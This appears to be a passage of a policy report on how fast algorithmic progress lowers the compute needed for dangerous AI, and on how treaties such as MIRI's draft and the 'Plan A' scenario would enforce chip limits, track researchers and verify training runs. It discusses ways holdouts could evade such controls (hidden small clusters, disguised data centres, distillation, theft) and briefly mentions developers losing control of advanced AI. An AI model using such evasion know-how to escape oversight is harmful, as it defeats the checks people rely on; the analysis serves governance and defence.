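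Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined scores from many tests into a single scale of capability and compared it with training compute. Its main method gave a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. A direct count like Scher's gave tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold, but the researchers considered it less reliable. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed all this work for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Ho added that his best guess might vary from day to day.

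In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year. This does not overturn Epoch AI's figure, because Tadepalli wanted to know how quickly the number of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips would grow. The pooled estimate therefore gives half its weight to the running costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and none to Scher's result.

### How one dataset gives three answers

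In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. They estimated that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

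They also looked for the smallest model that could reach one fixed and fairly low score. Among ten major developers, the record fell 50-fold over the period, or at least sixfold a year. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year. So the same data yield a rate near Ho's or Scher's, depending on whether the researcher follows the typical model or the record holder.

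Anyone who wants to be sure that no holdout succeeds has to consider the models that reach a given test score with the least compute. But these records are a poor guide to danger. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into test scores, and a small model can set a record because its makers specialised it for exam questions. A dangerous system would presumably need to be good at many things, including things its developer had not trained it to do.

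Several other problems push the catch-up estimates upwards:

- **Missing models.** Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so a researcher has to leave many of their models out. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Without an estimate for o1, Grok 3 becomes the starting point, and later models seem to have improved on it enormously. GPT-4 likewise counts as the first model to pass the lowest score that Scher tracked, although GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has no compute estimate, had passed it earlier.
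- **Accidents of timing.** GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies an improvement of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million-fold, in a year.
- **Changing tests.** The Intelligence Index includes recent benchmarks and tests of working with tools, which developers in 2023 were not aiming at. Newer models may also have seen test questions during training, or had training aimed at the tests.
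- **Longer thinking.** A reasoning model can make up for less training by doing more computation each time it answers. Counting only training compute makes it look cheaper than it is.

The older estimates are probably too low, because studies of pretraining miss the gains from post-training, and researchers who try to exclude distilled models also exclude one of the main ways followers catch up. Scher's critic, who considered 60-fold too high, agreed that threefold was too low. Tenfold is a reasonable rough estimate of recent catch-up progress, but this evidence doesn't rule out fourfold or thirtyfold.

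### Better algorithms or better data?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that most of the measured gain is algorithmic. Byrnes grants that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was a large advance when it replaced older designs in 2017 and 2018, and that a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data also mattered. Byrnes estimates that other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have added up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The remaining gains come from better data, distillation, and engineering that gets more out of particular chips. Such engineering gains are limited because no one can use more than 100% of a chip.

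Byrnes also thinks it is a coincidence that several well-known estimates agree on three- or fourfold. In this view, the historical figure for training largely reflects the Transformer and the 2022 correction, whose advantages grow with the size of the training run. The fall in running costs, which Gundlach and colleagues put at threefold, comes from distilling ever better large models into small ones. Amodei of Anthropic, who guessed fourfold, may have counted some hardware gains twice.

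Experiments give some evidence that algorithmic improvements save more computing power in larger training runs. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and other researchers retrained old and new types of model at several sizes. Epoch AI reports that in one comparison the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, although neither algorithm had changed. According to Tadepalli, the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Everything else contributed only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. The exact split is uncertain because the researchers had to extrapolate from experiments of at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to training runs of 10<sup>23</sup>, and they did not run their own tests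 of improvements in data.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small language model that costs $73 to train and matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving over seven years into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering, and eightfold from better data. Without the hardware savings, the gain is 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. That is much slower than Scher's rates and close to the 1.7-fold a year implied by the OpenAI figures that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021. But the nanochat comparison covers only one modest level of capability, and Scher's data come from the past few years, when companies were spending far more on data and post-training.

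If 16 chips are enough to train a dangerous system, enforcers face the same threat whether better data or better algorithms made that possible. But the source of the saving affects who can use it. Anyone can copy a published design change, while data that a company paid experts to write is available only to that company unless it leaks. Mertens and colleagues found that such proprietary advantages contributed about as much as shared progress to the shrinking of small models. A holdout without them would be less efficient than the record holder.

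Distillation can greatly reduce the computing power needed to reproduce an existing capability, but Epoch AI points out that it doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model on the same budget. If a halt comes before anyone has built a dangerous system, holdouts will have no such system to distil. They could still use today's models to generate training data and help with research, but the rate that applies to them is probably nearer the low estimates than 60-fold. If the halt comes after a company has built a dangerous system and others can copy it or collect its outputs, the high estimates become much more relevant.

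### Sixteen chips for a year

Consider a holdout with 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in theory, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, the cluster performs

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

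Now assume that a dangerous system would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today. Nobody knows the real number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the assumption amounts to saying that danger begins up to ten times above them. The holdout then has one five-thousandth of the compute it needs, and the system comes within its reach after

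$$t = \frac{\ln 5000}{\ln r}$$

years. That is about 7.8 years at threefold, 3.1 years at 16-fold and 2.1 years at 60-fold. The table adds two more rates, and shows what happens if the starting requirement is ten times lower or higher.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years if 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needed today | Years if 10<sup>27</sup> | Years if 10<sup>28</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9.0 | 12.3 | 15.6 |
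| 3× | 5.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

If algorithmic progress is fast, the starting figure hardly matters. A tenfold error in it moves the date by about two years if the computing power needed falls threefold a year, but by less than seven months if it falls 60-fold. Cutting the unmonitored limit from 16 chips to four would delay the date by fifteen months at the threefold rate but only four months at the 60-fold rate, so tighter chip limits do little to offset fast algorithmic progress.

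Barnett thinks that controlling compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous system. Such a chip has a third to a tenth of the computing power of an H100. On the same assumptions, the requirement would fall to that level in about 12 years if it fell threefold a year, 5 years at 16-fold and 3 years at 60-fold, provided the chip had enough memory to train the model. Controls would start to fail earlier inside monitored data centres, because a dangerous training run would fall below any fixed ceiling on training compute long before it could fit on a small cluster.

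Most of the simplifications in this calculation make the danger seem closer than it is. It assumes that the holdout spends the whole year on one run that works the first time, sets aside no compute for experiments, and is as efficient as the best developers in the world. It assumes that efficiency gains are as large on 16 chips as in a large data centre, although the improvements that have mattered most so far worked better at larger scale. It also assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, even though the companies responsible for much of the progress would have stopped. Whether progress would slow without them depends largely on how much it relies on large experiments.

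The calculation could also be too optimistic, because a dangerous system might need less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In that case, developers may already have enough compute and lack only the right method. Byrnes expects that a new kind of AI will eventually replace language models and need very little compute to train. Such a discovery would cut $C_0$ suddenly, and trends in today's models would not predict it. Barnett considers this possibility more speculative than ordinary progress, but warns that governments may be unable to tell when they have passed the point of no return.

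## Would algorithms keep improving if the leading developers stopped?

All of these rates come from years in which the richest AI companies were racing each other and spending more on compute each year. A halt would take away much of the money, staff and experiments behind the progress. How long limits on chips can hold depends largely on how far the rate would then drop. On the previous section's assumptions, a holdout with 16 H100s could train a dangerous system after about eight years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or after 21 years if it falls 1.5-fold a year.

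The answer depends partly on what the leading developers stop doing. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes two versions of a pause on capabilities. A company could end only its frontier training runs, or it could also end small-scale capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and product work. The narrower version might do little to slow algorithmic progress. Anthropic has warned that if governments limited only pretraining, laboratories could use the time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

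Many algorithmic improvements may remain to be found. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) point out that one measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen data has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the change came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

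### Improvements that need scale

An improvement is scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If most improvements are like this, people with few chips get less out of the methods they already know. They also have more trouble finding new ones, because a very good idea can look mediocre in a small test.

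*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an article for Epoch AI, describes how a team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, looked for such improvements in the history of language models. The team compared successive generations of the same model families, such as GPT and LLaMA, because training data probably changes less within a family than between families. It called an advance compute-independent if it helped small models and kept helping as they grew, and compute-dependent if it helped only at large scale. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, is compute-independent because it already helped the small networks of 2016. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is compute-dependent because it did little for the small models on which researchers tested it in 2019 and became important only once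 models were large enough for memory to run short.

The team then built some of these advances into a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model would have needed to do equally well without them. Three compute-independent advances together reduced the compute needed 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones gave almost no benefit or made the small model worse. According to earlier studies, compute-dependent advances can reduce the compute needed by large models 10- to 50-fold or more, and Josephson estimates that they account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

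These tests are limited support for such a strong claim. The team tested only one model size, so it could not observe whether any gain grew with scale, and it relied on published work to classify the advances. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances it found were the Transformer or its derivatives, so this is close to a study of a single invention.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did vary the size of their models in the experiments that showed the Transformer's advantage growing with scale. Their revised estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, about half the figure Tadepalli reports, and they attribute 352-fold of it to the Transformer. These figures apply to a training run of about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better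 hardware.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the measured progress required no new ideas. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and a scale-dependent method looks better each time the budget grows. In their example, developers train the same modern design with more compute every year. Its efficiency seems to rise 63% a year when measured against the older networks that the Transformer replaced, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress would end when budgets stopped growing, which is one reason Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

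### What researchers can find with few chips

Other evidence suggests that a good deal of research needs little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more operations than GPT-2's training took, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

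The Transformer is the best example of a scale-dependent advance, yet its inventors found it with little compute. They used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and 16 H100s could do the same amount of computing in less than two hours. Its advantage was also easy to see at small scale. A modern Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the older design even at the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

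Barnett's count has weaknesses. It treats a minor adjustment and the Transformer as one innovation each, so half the innovations could account for far less than half the progress. It leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work of confirming that a method still helps in large models. The compute used to develop a typical innovation was also rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation will require around 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2028, which would take 16 H100s about five years. However, researchers who were short of compute would probably use it more carefully and look for ideas that need little of it.

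Davidson had earlier objected to the XLab argument by saying that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. This matters for holdouts because a cluster of hundreds of H100s, which a leading company would use for a small experiment, would be illegal under MIRI's draft treaty.

Better data also helps small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, close to Byrnes's figure for nanochat. Using these recipes and datasets required no secret methods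 or large cluster, although discovering some of them may have required a large cluster.

Sixteen H100s provide 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year, more than ten times the compute of the training run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 3,360-fold gain. A holdout with those chips could therefore already get nearly all the scale-dependent gains up to 2023, except those that appear only in much larger runs. It would struggle to test new ideas, because if it divided its year into a hundred equal experiments, each would get 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

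A reasonable guess is that if the leading developers stopped all capability research, the compute needed would still fall, but by less than twofold a year, because those developers did and published part of the work behind the 1.9-fold rate. This guess is least certain for post-training, because nearly all this evidence concerns pretraining and nobody has done a comparable study of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models.

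### How holdouts learn from the leaders

A holdout doesn't have to make its own discoveries if it can obtain someone else's, most easily by reading published research. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on efficient distributed training, which would be especially useful to anyone hiding a training run by spreading it across many sites. A halt could stop new papers like these, but existing ones would remain available.

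Experts can also move, taking practical knowledge that papers leave out. After the Second World War, the United States recruited German rocket engineers through a secret programme, Project Overcast. A halt could put many AI researchers out of work, making them easier to recruit. Scher and colleagues cite a possible remedy, the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects.

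Distillation lets a holdout learn from a model it can use but doesn't possess. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They say the six have made millions of requests to American models since late 2024, often through grey-market intermediaries that hide where the requests come from. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and believe it has greatly shortened their timelines and cut their costs.

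DeepSeek-V3 is the standard example of what clever algorithms can do with limited hardware. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 31 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes the difference to algorithmic improvements. The agencies say DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of data the company obtained by distillation. Both explanations could be partly right. But the agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

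Reuters reached a more cautious view after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Its report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

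Each side has a motive for its answer, and the documents show that distillation is common but not how much of the gap it closed. If the American official is right, a halt by American developers would soon slow Chinese ones too, because they would have no better models to learn from. If the other two are right, Chinese developers could continue on their own. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

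Theft would give a holdout much more than distillation, since a stolen model has all the capabilities of the original. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, cited the risk of theft when he argued for a pause in an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. At some point, he thinks, the companies would probably lose the ability to control what they were building and would need to stop, but their security is too weak to keep someone from stealing the system or the techniques for building it while they waited. He therefore wants them to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summarises the proposal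 as a pause until both security and alignment are ready.

The argument holds for theft, because nobody can steal a method that nobody has discovered. But rivals can keep working during the pause and may catch up. They will gain little ground if most of their progress comes from copying the leaders, but more if it doesn't.

### Should governments restrict the research itself?

MIRI's draft treaty would go further than a voluntary pause by banning some AI research worldwide. Scher and colleagues argue that without this ban, limits on chips would fail in one of three ways. Steady progress in algorithms would force inspectors to look for smaller clusters every year, until even home computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible. A sudden improvement in algorithms could have the same effect with little warning. Or somebody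 could develop a working approach to AI that needs far less compute than deep learning, the method behind today's models.

Their example of a sudden jump is the Transformer, which they say cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). At a threefold yearly rate, another discovery of that size would bring a holdout's date forward by 1.8 years at once. Ho and colleagues credit the Transformer with about a fifth of nine years' algorithmic gains. Gundlach and colleagues, who allow its advantage to grow with scale, attribute 72% of the gains to it (in logarithmic terms). If the higher figure is closer to the truth, progress comes mostly in rare leaps, and the next leap threatens a treaty more than steady improvement does.

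The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on distributed training and better AI chips. An international body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must ban. The ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

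Checking compliance would depend on few people being able to do the restricted work. Scher and colleagues think that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development and that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They reached the second figure by counting 2,708 contributors to six leading models and allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Inspectors would also check that any medium-sized training run used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

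Staffing the interviews seems manageable. If officials interviewed everyone twice a year, and each interviewer handled 200 interviews a year, 50 interviewers could cover the 5,000 company researchers and 700 could cover all the conference-goers. The interviews might not uncover a determined liar, however. Barnett also warns that states may refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors, which would leave even an innocent state unable to prove its innocence.

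The checks are weakest against new approaches to AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative approach undetected. Millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so a list of 5,000 or even 70,000 names could easily omit someone who would find such an approach.

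Even so, a ban that some people evade could be worth having. Most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and they depend on colleagues, funding and published results. If a ban removed most of them from the field, the few who carried on in secret would have much less of all three. On the assumptions used earlier, cutting the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold would add about 13 years, even if some violators were never caught.

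The objection from scientific freedom is harder to answer. The obvious precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether that violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But the biologists acted voluntarily, and the draft calls for penalties severe enough to deter. The paper also raises the possibility of treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

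AI research is also harder to restrict than bomb design. Much of the knowledge is already public, and a method developed to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one. The XLab paper *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) says that few governments try to monitor or shape algorithmic research, partly because they worry about innovation and their own capacity for oversight. Yet it argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not be enough to stop progress in language models.

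Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously, in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This argument is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't would be giving up a real freedom to prevent a danger they consider remote.

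### When AI does the research

Restrictions on researchers work best while researchers are scarce. When Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty in 2025, they judged that running existing AI systems would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. By November 2026, Christiano was describing AI development as increasingly automated. If a model can do the work of a skilled AI researcher, anyone with its weights and a few chips can run copies of it.

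A government could then staff a secret laboratory without recruiting any well-known scientists. Officials would have fewer people to interview, and fewer people would know enough to blow the whistle. Inspectors would need to find out how every sizeable cluster was being used, including clusters that only ran existing models. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder than detecting a training run.

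Researchers disagree about how much the copies could achieve. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, sets out the case for explosive progress, which is that an AI even slightly better than every human researcher could be decisive because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, thinks research still gets stuck wherever the models are weak, for example in judgement or in checking their own work. A model may write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive.

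A holdout would also have to split its chips between running copies of the AI researcher and running its experiments. Scale-dependence makes this shortage worse. Davidson agrees that scale-dependence counts against rapid self-improvement through software alone, but thinks the effect on leading companies is small, because they probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and training runs grow too little in that time to inflate the result much. That reasoning applies to companies with enormous clusters, but a group with 16 chips couldn't test whether an idea works at the scale of a frontier model, however many ideas its AI produced.

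A holdout with few chips could still make progress on work that needs little computing. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list took a negligible number of operations, and an AI researcher might be well suited to cleaning up training data or rewriting code to run faster. A state with thousands of hidden chips would be in a far better position, since it could run many copies of the AI researcher and still have enough computing left for serious experiments.

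The timing of a halt therefore matters more for research restrictions than for limits on chips. If governments act before a model that can automate AI research spreads beyond its developer, they have to watch thousands of people, most of whom are easy to identify. If they act afterwards, algorithms could keep improving even if officials monitored every human expert.

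## What would enforcement that people can inspect consist of?

Two groups have written complete plans for enforcement that relies on inspectors, registers and measurements. Under MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, governments would stop AI from becoming more capable until they were confident that superintelligence would be safe, which might take decades. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments inspect each other's AI development but let it continue under shared rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

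Both plans depend mainly on controlling chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports that choice, describing computing power as one of the most promising things to check because frontier developers can't do without it. Governments can control where the chips go, change how companies design them, or both.

### MIRI's halt

Scher and colleagues propose regulating training runs by size. Anyone could train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without approval. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Larger runs would be illegal, except for uses that officials judge safe, such as self-driving cars. Nobody could give an existing model more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training.

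Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Chips would count as a group if they share a building, have fast connections or work on a task together, so an owner couldn't escape the rule by dividing a cluster on paper. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would keep ownership of their chips, as all owners would, but might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely.

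The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed on low-precision arithmetic, would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. This speed is about 2.5 times what was assumed earlier for a holdout with 16 chips. A hobbyist could therefore use up the whole unsupervised allowance, but an illegal run would be very slow.

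The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. Governments would look for the largest clusters first, since these are the easiest to find and could be used to break the rules soonest. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take two years. This timetable comes from an appendix and conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register everything. The appendix is more believable, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

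Inspectors can search for large sites using ordinary evidence. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts and need power lines that show up in satellite images. A state could disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, and inspectors might have to visit every smelter to rule that out. To find smaller clusters, they would depend more on sales records, interviews with technicians, and payments to owners who come forward.

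### Why the ceiling is so low

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Under a ceiling at that level, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one from scratch with that much compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it or knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They therefore set the ceiling below the level at which they expect danger, leaving room for better algorithms to increase what a developer can get from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

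Governments have before accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each.

The safety margin in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is already shrinking. Epoch AI's best guess is that training becomes ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in November 2026 could get as much from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as from 10<sup>25</sup> when MIRI published the draft. Governments that adopted the treaty now would need a lower compute ceiling to get the protection it originally offered.

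The treaty also has to come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run. Under the current draft, inspectors mostly have to tell training from ordinary use, and the two look different from outside because chips in a training run exchange far more data. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to tell harmful use from harmless use, which can look identical unless they examine what the model is doing. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks would be more invasive and might become impossible.

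Some models may already be close to that point, given how automated Christiano says AI development has become. If a model now in use can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty aimed at training already has a gap.

### Plan A

Plan A starts similarly. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the American and Chinese governments first take joint control of new chips. They then locate existing chips and aim to move 98.5% of them into "whitesites", data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

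*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, describes a worldwide pause on new training runs during which people can keep using existing models while the governments negotiate rules for resuming training. In this scenario, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek resume training inside the monitored sites in the early 2030s, under a limit on model capability that the two governments raise together. The governments stop raising the limit in the mid-2030s, when AIs match top human experts, and set those AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, if people have become confident that the AIs are trustworthy, development continues to superintelligence.

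The other large difference from MIRI's treaty is "total research transparency". In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary, Daniel Kokotajlo says companies would publish what happens in their frontier training centres, including model designs and training methods. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects publication to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make the agreement easier to enforce.

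Companies would not publish the weights of their best models, because a covert project could use those models to do its research. In the scenario's default forecast, it takes only two months to go from an AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence, so a project that obtained such a model might need little else to get there.

Plan A also lets the number of chips grow enormously, which would make a race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. The scenario's safeguard is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips rather than lose them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

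This arrangement is ingenious, but it requires each government to put its most valuable industrial assets within reach of its main rival and be willing to wreck them. hardlyworking1 reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks building so many data centres makes sense only if scaling up quickly brings large benefits, verification works, and the chips really would be destroyed. MIRI's draft handles withdrawal more simply, by requiring a departing government to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but left these out of the draft.

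Kokotajlo's group considered a complete pause, which it calls Plan S, and thinks even a well-run one would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It therefore wants to use the time to build AIs that can help with alignment. MIRI considers relying on AIs for that an irresponsible gamble. The choice between the plans depends heavily on this disagreement and on how long a treaty can last, and inspectors can't settle either question.

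### From the factory to a training run

Suppose that under MIRI's treaty a company wants to train a translation model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on 1,000 new H100s. That much compute is ten times the unsupervised limit and a tenth of the ceiling.

Inspection would start at the chip factories. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants make most of those used for AI. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory these chips use. An inspector can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large amount of this memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors would follow each chip through packaging, testing and assembly into a server. A factory that refused to allow this would have to stop making AI chips.

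The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing vehicles and x-raying some of them. But a chip fits in a pocket, whereas a missile needs a large truck, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to watch the production line as well as the gate.

The company would then give at least 14 days' notice before moving the chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Its government would enter the chips' location, type and serial numbers in a register that it updates at least every 90 days. From then on, inspectors could compare the chips in the building with the register. A broken chip would still count as working until officials certified its destruction, because otherwise a company could report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

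Before training, the company would hand over its code and an estimate of the compute it would use, and let officials examine its data under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either could refuse permission to train.

During the run, inspectors would need to know that the chips were doing what the company had declared. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, engineers working on verification have mostly agreed on how to check this. The company declares its computations, devices outside the chips record what passes between them, and inspectors check the declaration on a separate, isolated cluster, so neither government has to trust the other's chips.

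*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents a design for the recording devices. Data travels between servers as light in optical fibres, and a passive splitter can divert some of that light for recording. The splitter has no processor that either side might have tampered with. The inspectors can then pick parts of the record at random, repeat those computations on their own cluster and compare the results.

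They don't have to repeat much. If they rerun a random fraction $p$ of the pieces, and the company has lied about $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one lie is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Rerunning 1% of a company's computations gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching it if it falsified 300 of them, but less than 10% if it falsified ten. The method therefore suits large violations such as a forbidden training run, which involves a great many computations. It works only if the company records everything and rerunning a computation gives the same result. Software for repeatable computations exists, and Thinking Machines reports that it reduces speed by about 5%.

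A computation can match the record and still be harmful, because a company could declare its code truthfully and hide a forbidden method in a part that the inspectors didn't understand. The inspectors therefore also need the list of approved methods.

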